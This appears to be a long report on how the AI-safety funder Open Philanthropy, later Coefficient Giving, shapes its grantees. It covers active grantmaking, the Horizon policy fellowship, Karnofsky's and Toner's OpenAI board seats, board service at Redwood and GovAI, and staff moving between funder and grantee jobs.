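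One proposed remedy was that a funder could publish detailed project plans and let people compete to run them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already collects project ideas from outsiders who do not expect to lead them, develops those it judges best, and helps find funders and leaders. Others doubted that designing projects could be fully separated from choosing who runs them, because grantmakers learn what the field needs partly by judging applications.

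A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why Coefficient was short of staff. He could name five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million well, and the fund's temporary recruits were able to find such groups. Muehlhauser replied that a group doing good work can still fall below Coefficient's standard for value per dollar, be waiting for someone to investigate it, or want money from other funders so that it depends less on Coefficient. He also thought most of the staff time his team gained would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking, which need far more time and knowledge than responding to applications.

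His reply explains the shortage but doesn't show whether the extra time is worthwhile. The best evidence for active grantmaking would compare organisations that funders designed with organisations that applied on their own, but nobody in the debate offered such a comparison. A well-known success partly supports the other side. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, on a summer training programme that some students were running as a side project when it received $250,000 in 2019. It grew into MATS, which now trains several groups of around 100 people a year for careers in AI safety. The students already believed that the programme should exist, and the funder helped by taking them seriously early.

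Designing projects can also make a grantmaker's mistakes larger. A grantmaker who wrongly rejects an application loses one project, which another funder may still fund. If the same grantmaker creates five organisations from one mistaken idea, five teams may spend years on it. Open Philanthropy worried in 2020 about this sign uncertainty, meaning doubt over whether a project will do good or harm, and a funder that now designs more of its own projects needs to be more confident that they will do good. That confidence seems reasonable for a narrow technical gap, such as missing security software, but is harder to justify for a contested policy question.

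### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and places them in US government offices and think tanks. It began as an Open Philanthropy programme. In 2021, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* said the programme aimed to bring more people into US policy work that bears on the funder's long-term concerns, especially AI and biosecurity. Muehlhauser was the fellowship's program officer. Applicants had to explain, among other things, how their interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals.

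The first class had 15 fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, where one worked for Senator Martin Heinrich. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the cost as $2,869,940, which paid for grants to fellows and some of their hosts, and part of the running costs.

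According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, most fellows in the next round would train part-time for ten weeks and then look for a host with the programme's help. A fellow needed a host's agreement to start, and a second term needed the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had chosen the general subject, but it did not choose each fellow's office or daily tasks.

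Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, says the idea came from his time recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had helped launch with funding mainly from Open Philanthropy. In 2019 he met technical experts there who wanted to work in policy but had no experience of it, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal organisation for the project, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it. He says that he ran it independently and always planned to turn it into a separate body.

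On this account, Horizon does not quite fit Muehlhauser's three steps, because its founder brought the idea to Open Philanthropy. But the funder gave the programme its original name, its legal home, nearly all of its early funding and a stated purpose. Horizon became a separate institute in 2022, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy.

The connection became controversial in 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon and, through it, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal,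 who was proposing that the government license companies to develop advanced AI.

The critics Politico quoted had two main complaints, one about the subject and the other about who pays people who work on laws. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on speculative dangers would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licences would protect the few companies able to get them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial links to Open Philanthropy or its donors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

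Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to the funder. Even then, he said, the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He denied that financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees, and said that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, and that Horizon did not send fellows to particular congressional offices or test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

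Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Levine's statement can still be accurate if the consultants made all the selections, but they were selecting for a programme whose aims the funder had published under its own name. A programme can look for interest in a subject without requiring an opinion on it, but people who want to work on long-term risks are probably more likely than others to think those risks are serious.

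Zwetsloot answered the point about bias more fully in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and gave examples that had little to do with catastrophe, such as checking AI tools for fairness. Horizon's written policy is to refuse money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. The policy is a sensible safeguard against improper requests, but it doesn't change the choice of AI and biosecurity as the fields that most deserved extra staff. The offices were also free to disagree with the fellows. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy and the fellow always worked under senior staff.

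Politico's article documents who paid the fellows and where they worked, but nothing in it shows Open Philanthropy telling a fellow what to write. The funding and placements matter because a congressional office with no other AI specialist may rely heavily on the one it gets for free, even if that person is scrupulously neutral. Zwetsloot himself said that government should have such experts on its own permanent staff.

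It was also unclear how much Horizon still depended on its first funder. Levine would not say how much was spent on the fellows after the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about two-fifths of the roughly $30 million in grants it shows for 2022 to 2024. The true share could be larger, because several other big grants came through organizations such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which pass on gifts from donors they don't have to name.

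Critics were still judging Horizon partly by who first funded it in November 2025, three years after it became a separate institute. That month, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's fellows had at times worked on policies that affected effective altruists' goals.

### Strategy papers and their authors

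When a program officer and a grantee write a strategy paper together, readers can see the connection and allow for it if both sign, but not if the officer contributes half the ideas and only the grantee signs. Few AI governance papers seem to have named authors from both a funder and its grantee. Open Philanthropy alone published its 2020 account and the terms of the fellowship, and Coefficient alone published the call for Tailwind, though grantees may have contributed to any of them.

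One reason may be that funders do much of their strategy writing in memos. Hazell wrote some for Coefficient Giving's leaders to influence how they thought about whole areas of funding, and says writing them for the wider field is also part of the job. Coefficient wants staff on its team for urgent AI projects to write memos that change how researchers, decision makers and other funders think, and then to turn the ideas into programmes or new hires. A grantee may adopt an idea from such a memo because they found it convincing, but readers of the grantee's next report can't tell where the idea came from unless the grantee cites the memo.

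Grantees' policy proposals can be just as hard to trace, because when they circulate privately the public cannot check who wrote them or who funded the writers. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. According to Politico, he described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on risks from advanced AI. A RAND spokesperson said that the plan was not yet final and that funders could not influence RAND's analysis. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy helped to write the plan.

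Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote strategy for the field under his own name. In 2023 he took leave from the funder to work on AI safety standards, which set out how companies should test their models and when they should add safeguards or stop. Politico described him that autumn as the funder's director of AI strategy. In 2024, as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he argued for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises specific safeguards if its models reach a certain dangerous ability. Carnegie had hosted two of Open Philanthropy's first 15 fellows.

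He wrote that proposal alone rather than with a grantee, but some of the people best placed to criticise his ideas about standards worked for groups that Open Philanthropy funded. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that such standards would cover. Readers who knew him only as a Carnegie scholar would not have known about either connection.

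## A grantmaker on the grantee's board

Holden Karnofsky argued for his ideas about AI safety as a writer and funder, and for about four years he could also vote on them as a director of OpenAI. OpenAI had accepted a large grant from Open Philanthropy, which he ran at the time. A board seat gives a grantmaker formal power inside the grantee and, unlike an advisory role, a legal duty to it.

### What a director gains and owes

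Suppose the three researchers with the data-centre study have set up a nonprofit, and their grantmaker sits on its five-member board. An adviser could only suggest that they study chips instead of buildings, but a director can also vote against a budget that funds more work on buildings and, with two allies, dismiss a chief executive who insists on it. The grantmaker can't decide anything alone with one vote in five, but the other directors know that the grantmaker may also recommend for or against the next grant, so they may give that vote more weight than their own.

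A director also normally sees the accounts, the chief executive's appraisal and serious staff complaints, and hears about any talks with other funders. Grantees told Simply Secure that they hid their weaknesses from the staff member in charge of their grant, but a chief executive who hides them from a director is failing at the job. The grantmaker might learn that the group could survive for nine months without a renewal, or that it is quietly negotiating with another foundation. Either fact would help the funder decide how much to offer, but the director has to keep both confidential.

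Under US law, a director owes the organisation a duty of care, which means preparing and paying attention, and a duty of loyalty, which comes before loyalty to any employer. A charity has no shareholders, so its interest lies mainly in its charitable purpose. Directors can therefore vote to shrink or even close it without breaching the duty of loyalty, if that serves the purpose best. A second job with a funder does not in itself breach that duty either. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to tell the board about it and stay out of the discussion and the vote.

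A funder may require a board seat as a condition of a grant. Whatever the director in that seat then persuades the board to do is not a grant condition, so it counts as informal influence, even though the director has a formal vote.

### Renewals, mergers and changes of mission

A grantmaker's loyalties to the funder and to the group clash most often over renewal. The group wants the largest and most flexible grant possible, while the funder wants to pay no more than the work is worth compared with other uses of the money. Suppose the grantmaker learns at a board meeting that the chief executive is likely to resign. A good grant investigator would put this in the recommendation, but a loyal director would keep quiet until the board decided to announce it. The grantmaker can withdraw from the investigation, but then a colleague who knows less about the group will take over and may make a mistake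 the grantmaker could have prevented.

A merger is harder to handle, because the funder may have an interest in both sides. If another grantee also studies data centres, the funder might save money and get better work by supporting one combined group. The directors have to ask whether the merger would serve their own group's purpose, and on what terms. The grantmaker may well be right that the merger is a good idea, since few others have seen both groups' plans. But the grantmaker would be negotiating for one group while helping to decide the other's funding.

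The researchers might also want to change their mission. Suppose they come to think that AI's effect on jobs is more urgent than inspections, but their funder pays only for work on catastrophic risks, and the grantmaker votes against the change. The grantmaker could be acting entirely out of loyalty to the group, because losing the main funder might ruin it, and any sensible director would consider that. The grantmaker could also be trying to keep a good team working on the funder's subject. Others can't tell the reason from the vote, and the grantmaker may not be sure of it either. Recusal is little help if the mission changes gradually, over several years of budgets and hires, because no single vote decides it.

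### Directors, observers and advisory boards

A board observer often reads the same papers as the directors but has no vote, normally owes no duty of loyalty, and is bound only by the confidentiality terms they have agreed to. *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* (Laird, 2023) reported that OpenAI gave its investor Microsoft a non-voting seat when it announced a new board in November 2023.

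One person can be a director of one organisation and an observer on the board of a related one. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board and would be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. A funder's observer may affect a meeting without having a vote, because the directors may not want to criticise the funder in front of its employee.

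An advisory board normally has no legal authority, but it can have more power than its name suggests. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford, had an advisory board before it became legally independent. The trustees of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects, then had legal authority over GovAI. GovAI wrote that it was committed to following its advisory board's recommendations "although they are not yet binding", and that the advisers would later become its trustees. A funder's employee on that board had no legal vote but a good deal more power than an ordinary adviser.

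### The $30 million partnership with OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old, working mostly on technical AI research. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing that its executive director, Karnofsky, join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

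The board seat was the main attraction for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought general support would probably do good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Good Ventures gave the same reason in its record of the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with one of the few organisations outside universities and governments that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, now part of Google, fitted this description best.

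OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, an approach that Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous if some discoveries had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement between the two organisations, though it expected that some might arise. It saw their different starting points as an advantage because each side might learn from the other.

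Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, for all-staff and other meetings. He expected to argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, wherever there was promising work to do. He also planned to push for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to connect OpenAI with groups worried about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded.

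Karnofsky's weekly visits to OpenAI were unusual for a director, and they may have mattered as much as his vote because they let him talk to the researchers. He could easily be outvoted, since OpenAI's 2017 tax filing lists six directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years. It would consider whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organisations agreed about AI risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. But the person who knew most about these questions was a director who owed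 OpenAI a duty of confidentiality.

Outsiders still cannot tell what the seat achieved. Defenders of the grant have said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. One recalled hearing that the seat had led to improvements that non-disclosure agreements kept secret, which may be true but which outsiders cannot check. Critics argue that the money may have sped up OpenAI's work and so made AI more dangerous. Defenders reply that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have gone to other donors or investors sooner.

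Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Karnofsky, its top executive, had close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In its disclosure, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether those two had given their views on this choice. It had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, so the choice did not rest on those two advisers alone.

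### Karnofsky's departure and Toner's appointment

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board after the grant's three years of payments were due to end. Loeber found him in OpenAI's tax filings for every year from 2017 to 2021, and Fortune (2025) gives the same years for his service. Unless Open Philanthropy was considering another grant, his influence by then came from his vote and his arguments rather than the prospect of more funding.

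Nobody announced his departure at the time, and the exact date is not public. According to Loeber, he resigned in the autumn of 2021 and cited a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a direct competitor, with her brother. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the personal tie in 2017.

OpenAI announced on September 8, 2021 that Helen Toner had joined its board. It mentioned that she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, and that she was director of strategy at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded (OpenAI 2021). It did not mention Karnofsky or describe the seat as belonging to Open Philanthropy. In October or November, OpenAI removed his name from the list of directors on its website and added hers. Its tax filing for 2021 lists both, but the filing covers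 everyone who served during the year, so it doesn't show whether they were on the board at the same time.

It is less certain whether Karnofsky chose Toner to succeed him. Loeber inferred that he did, because they had both worked at Open Philanthropy and the seat appeared to be permanent. Wikipedia's article *Helen Toner* states that he invited her to replace him. That is plausible, since departing directors often suggest a successor, but the 2017 grant page named only Karnofsky and did not mention any right for the funder to choose his successor. One reader replied to Loeber that the original arrangement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have forced OpenAI to accept her.

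### The events of November 2023

Three of OpenAI's nine directors left in the first seven months of 2023, and the remaining six did not replace them. According to Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a summary of New York Times reporting, the board had been fighting for more than a year over issues including who should fill empty seats.

That autumn Toner published a paper through her research job that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly saw as critical of the company. He reprimanded her and tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which cites the New York Times. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, testified in 2025 that he had thought it close to obviously inappropriate for a board member to publish such a paper, and that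 he had at one point supported removing her. A researcher who is also a director is supposed to publish honest comparisons but has to consider whether they will hurt the organisation. A program officer on a grantee's board would face a similar conflict if the funder wanted a frank public assessment of the grantee.

On November 17 Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman. The board said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" but gave no details, as CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* reported. Toner later gave an example in an interview, saying that one reason for the dismissal was that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, according to Robison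 (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Most company directors could hardly say this, because they serve shareholders, but OpenAI's directors governed a nonprofit and owed their loyalty to its purpose. They could, at least in principle, sacrifice the business for it.

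Sutskever testified that the directors and Anthropic also discussed merging Anthropic with OpenAI that weekend, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If Karnofsky had still been a director, he would have had to decide whether to merge OpenAI with a company whose president was his wife.

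Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Toner's seat as ending on November 29, 2023. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI and found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy took part in the decision. Loeber objected that Toner and McCauley both sat on GovAI's advisory board with an Open Philanthropy employee, and thought this made their votes on OpenAI's board too predictable. They did serve together, but that does not explain their votes, because Sutskever and D'Angelo voted the same way and were not on GovAI's advisory board.

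OpenAI was a laboratory, so its board is a poor guide to how a funder's vote would work in a small research group. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had other large sources of money, which it noted was less true of its other grantees in the field. OpenAI's nonprofit board also came to control a business, and Fan and Nguyen connect this structure with the friction on the board. A governance group usually has no investors or product. It may also get most of its budget from one funder, so a director from that funder would probably get more deference than Karnofsky did at OpenAI.

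The case shows that a funder may keep little of what it gains through a board seat. Open Philanthropy had no announced right to the seat after Karnofsky left, and by the end of 2023 his apparent successor had left the board too. Because board discussions were confidential, it was also hard to show anyone else what the seat had achieved. Both problems could arise at a governance group of any size.

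### Funder staff on other boards

Karnofsky also sat on the board of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. In October 2021 the board's only members were Karnofsky, Christiano and Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, so Karnofsky had a third of the votes, twice his share at OpenAI in 2017. By July 2022 Redwood had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Redwood Research*, an entry in an online reference on effective altruism.

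Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy employee, later sat on the board of Redwood Research, which listed her as a member in November 2024 and again in September 2025. Redwood described her as the leader of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical research into catastrophic risks from AI, which is the kind of research Redwood does. She may not have investigated or approved any grant to Redwood, since a colleague could have done both. But that colleague might have found it awkward to recommend against a group when one of its board members led the grantmaking programme.

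Redwood still depended on the same funder a year later. In September 2026 Stan reported that Redwood was operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Cotra's seat in 2025 is not evidence that she had any part in that grant.

Cotra joined GovAI's advisory board when the organization relaunched as a nonprofit after leaving Oxford University in 2021. GovAI's report covering 2023 and early 2024 still listed her as a member, and as a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy. The other four members were Toner, McCauley, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, who worked at Google DeepMind. GovAI had promised to follow the board's recommendations. While Cotra was on the board, GovAI wrote that most of its funding so far had come from Open Philanthropy.

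GovAI also had a conflict-of-interest rule and mentioned Dafoe's two roles as a reason for care. It asked people with moderate or strong conflicts to withdraw from a decision, and those with strong conflicts to give no opinion on it. This is stricter than only leaving the room for the vote, since a director who does that can easily persuade the others beforehand.

GovAI planned to revise the advisory board in 2024 and then turn it into the formal board of directors. In September 2025 GovAI said the board included people from "academia, philanthropy, and the policy community", without naming them. It is unclear whether Cotra ever became a voting director. By November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed the directors as Toner, McCauley, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The page does not describe any of them as working for a funder. Michael Aird,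 who directs Longview Philanthropy's AI programme, appears there only as an affiliate, one of more than 20 people with a loose connection to the group.

A funder can influence a grantee without holding a board seat. Open Philanthropy listed two grants to GovAI in November 2024 and two in February 2025, worth $4.4 million in all. The largest was $3 million in general support, which gives GovAI freedom in how to spend it, but GovAI would still have to consider how Open Philanthropy would see a major change of direction.

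In these cases, the funder's staff are confirmed to have held board votes only at a laboratory and a technical research group. At GovAI, the one governance group among them, the confirmed role was advisory. These cases are too few to show how common the practice is. US nonprofits name their directors in annual tax filings, but the filings generally don't give a director's outside employer, so finding more cases would require looking up each person and matching the dates. Think tanks inside universities, such as CSET, do not file separately. A group's website may also miss a board seat that began and ended between two saved copies.

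### The case for investors on boards

Outside AI, some funders regard a board seat as part of the help they offer. This approach, called venture philanthropy, borrows from venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and often take seats on their boards. Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman made an influential case for it in the Harvard Business Review in 1997, arguing that foundations should do more than pay for programmes and should learn from investors who stay close to a company for years and help it build a strong organisation.

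The Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, a US funder of young social organisations, has usually offered up to $300,000 over three years, with a member of its staff on the grantee's board for the same period. The fixed term is useful because both sides know from the start when the funder's vote will end. A founder who has never managed staff or read a balance sheet may value an experienced director more than the money.

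Defenders of the OpenAI grant have made the same comparison, noting that start-ups commonly give board seats to their main early investors. But an investor owns part of the company and gains when its value rises, so investor and company usually want the same thing, though they may disagree about when to sell or how much risk to take. A foundation owns no part of the grantee and wants a certain effect on the world, such as a lower risk of catastrophe. It may change its mind about how to achieve that effect. If it does, a director from the foundation has to separate what the grantee was set up to do from what the foundation now prefers.

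There is some evidence that donors on boards are good for nonprofits. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen suggested in 1983 that large donors join boards to watch how a charity spends their gifts, since it has no shareholders to do so. Jeffrey Callen, April Klein and Daniel Tinkelman tested this in a 2003 study of nonprofits in New York State. They found that major donors on the board were associated with greater efficiency, which they measured from how the organisations spent their money.

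This may be because the donors prevented waste, or because they preferred to join organisations that were already well run. The result also concerns donors giving their own money, while a program officer gives away somebody else's and answers to an employer. Efficient spending is also a weak test for a research group, since GovAI could have very low overheads and still avoid a question its main funder disliked.

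### Coefficient's advice against board service

Coefficient Giving has moved away from the venture philanthropy approach, at least in its public advice to staff. In the version of its *Conflict of Interest Policy* published by June 2026, Coefficient warns that a director's duties of confidentiality and loyalty can conflict with that person's responsibilities at Coefficient. "We generally discourage board service", it writes, especially at grantees and potential grantees. Coefficient still allows board service "under certain conditions", which it does not list. It encourages staff to consider becoming board observers or giving detailed feedback instead.

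Open Philanthropy's public summary from August 2025 had no such passage. It mentioned boards only in an example of a conflict, in which an employee sits on the board of a company that sells services to the funder. Both texts summarise a longer internal policy, so staff may have received the same advice earlier. Coefficient does not explain the addition, and nothing in the text connects it with OpenAI or Redwood.

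The advice largely solves Coefficient's legal problem. A grantmaker who is not a director has no director's duty of loyalty to the grantee, and can investigate whether to renew the grant without having voted on the grantee's budget. The advice also prevents situations like Redwood's in 2021, when one person from the main funder held a third of the board's votes.

The grantee gives up some protection in exchange. A director from the funder has to put the grantee first in the boardroom, at least in law, but an observer may attend purely on the funder's behalf. If the data-centre group discusses how long it could last without a renewal, an observer could report this to the people deciding on the grant, unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it. The group could ask the observer to leave for that part of the meeting, though a small group may find it awkward to ask this of its main funder.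 It would be easier to agree before the first meeting that observers leave whenever the board discusses money.

Detailed feedback, the other alternative that Coefficient suggests, brings back the problem of advice from someone who controls a grant.

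## Moving between funder and grantee jobs

A grantmaker who follows Coefficient's advice and stays off grantees' boards may still go to work for a grantee later, or may have come from one. Changing jobs can create conflicts of interest because people remember what they learned, stay friends with former colleagues, and may think about a new job long before they take it. The conflict seems smaller than when a grantmaker joins a board, because most of the old duties end before the new ones begin.

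### What people take with them

Suppose one of the three researchers leaves the data-centre study for a job at the foundation that pays for it. She knows which other groups are good at this kind of research and where her old group is weak, and the foundation probably hired her partly for that knowledge. After two years of working on inspections, she also believes they matter, and she is loyal to two friends whose salaries may soon depend on her. When they apply for a renewal, she will understand the proposal better than anyone else at the foundation, but she may judge it more leniently.

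The possibility of a job at a foundation can affect researchers who never get one. Grantmakers watch their grantees work for years, so they can assess them as possible hires. A researcher who hopes to join the foundation has a reason not to publish criticism of its strategy, even if her group's grant is safe. If she asks to cut such criticism from the group's work, her colleagues may not know why. Grantmakers who recruit founders can also help people get jobs elsewhere.

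A grantmaker who joins a grantee knows which arguments persuade the foundation's chief executive, what its staff recommended in internal memos, and what rival groups wrote in their confidential proposals. Former colleagues will judge the grantee's next application, and they may find it hard to refuse a friend. A grantmaker who wants to work for a group also has a personal reason, while still at the foundation, to keep that group well funded.

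People who move between foundations take their contacts and standards with them. This helps a new foundation that does not yet know whom to trust. But a group that one foundation turned down may face the same person, or the same opinions, at the next. A grantmaker who hopes to move to a richer foundation may also be reluctant to disagree with it about a group they both fund.

### From a think tank to its funder

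Caleb Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, in 2022 and became its co-chief executive. In July 2026 he joined Coefficient Giving as its first managing director of public policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He oversees its work on US AI policy, its government relations, and its Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress. Coefficient had been an early supporter of IFP.

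Coefficient wrote that it had long been impressed by Watney's knowledge of policy and eye for talent, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run its US AI policy grantmaking, helped to recruit him. There is no sign that Watney shaped IFP's research with a job at Coefficient in mind. A funder looking for a policy expert would be likely to consider someone whose organisation it had supported almost from the start.

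Watney had managed IFP's AI work, so he probably knows many of the groups that will now apply to his team. Some may have worked with IFP, and others may have competed with it for staff and money. Coefficient Giving expects each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, so his opinions of these groups could greatly affect their funding.

Decisions about IFP are the most obvious difficulty. Coefficient did not say in the announcement whether Watney would recuse himself from them, though its internal conflict policy may require it. Recusal would be awkward in any case, because Matt Clancy, who directs the Abundance and Growth Fund, is a former IFP colleague of Watney's and now works under him. If IFP applied to the fund and both men recused themselves, the decision might fall to someone junior to them. Muehlhauser's team could take an application about AI, since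 it may still make some US policy grants, but Coefficient hopes Watney will eventually handle all of that work.

In June 2025, Ryan Fugate moved from director of operations at GovAI to chief of staff for AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, according to the funder's staff page, *Ryan Fugate*. GovAI lost an experienced manager to its main funder, which had listed two grants to GovAI four months earlier. The timing does not suggest a bargain, because GovAI had depended on Open Philanthropy for years.

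Coefficient described the chief of staff post as "a senior generalist role, not a grantmaking role" in a notice reposted by Jobera. Fugate has since become a senior program officer on the team for urgent AI projects, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ryan Fugate*. Someone can therefore join a funder in a job with no say over grants and gain that say later. Any limits on dealing with a former employer should account for this.

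Alex Lawsen left 80,000 Hours, where he managed career advisers, for Coefficient in August 2023. He now works on the governance of AI companies and sits on the board of 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds. His board seat is presumably one of the exceptions to Coefficient's advice against board service. His job does not obviously include grants to 80,000 Hours, but colleagues who work on those grants will know that he is one of its directors.

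### Where Coefficient's grantmakers came from

Versions of Coefficient's staff pages from November 2025 to September 2026 give biographies of 15 people who work on AI governance or US AI policy. Twelve make grants or lead teams that do, and three are policy advisers. Six of the 12 grantmakers had worked at an organisation that Coefficient is known to have funded. Fugate, Trevor Levin, Catherine Brewer and Julian Hazell had been at GovAI, Caleb Watney at IFP, and Alex Lawsen at 80,000 Hours.

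The figure drops to four of 12 if summer research fellowships, which Levin and Brewer held at GovAI, don't count as working for a grantee. Such a fellowship probably creates less loyalty than running an organisation.

Counting everyone who had worked for a nonprofit other than a foundation, regardless of who funded it, raises the total to eight of 12. This adds Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined in 2015, and Ben Goldhaber, who joined in April 2026 after working at the research group FAR.AI and at the Future of Life Foundation, where he helped start new organisations. Of the other four, Nick Gabrieli had done research as an undergraduate, Ed Williams had worked in the British civil service and in consulting, Will Henshall had worked at TIME magazine and the consultancy Bain, and Samantha Wright had funded climate communications at another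 foundation.

These numbers are rough. The biographies do not cover the whole team, leaving out at least Abbey Chaver, who funds work on AI security. The pages date from different months, so the 12 people may not all have worked at Coefficient at the same time. Short biographies also leave out some jobs. Some of the other nonprofits may have received Coefficient's money too, which would raise the count of people from grantees above six.

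A similar count for the Survival and Flourishing Fund would mean something different, because its short-term recruits may keep jobs elsewhere in the field while they recommend grants. They could therefore have ties to both funders and grantees without changing jobs.

Coefficient does not seem unusual in hiring from nonprofits. In Buteau and colleagues' survey of US program officers, 79% had worked at a nonprofit, compared with 67% of the 12 grantmakers at Coefficient. Two more people with nonprofit experience would raise Coefficient's share to 83%, so the difference means little. Among the surveyed officers who had worked at a nonprofit, 71% had helped raise money from foundations, and a third had often dealt with foundation staff.

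That survey did not cover whether the officers came from groups that their own foundation funded, which matters more for conflicts of interest. In a field with many funders, such as education, an officer can easily have worked for a nonprofit that depended on a different funder. This is much less likely in AI governance, where one funder dominates.

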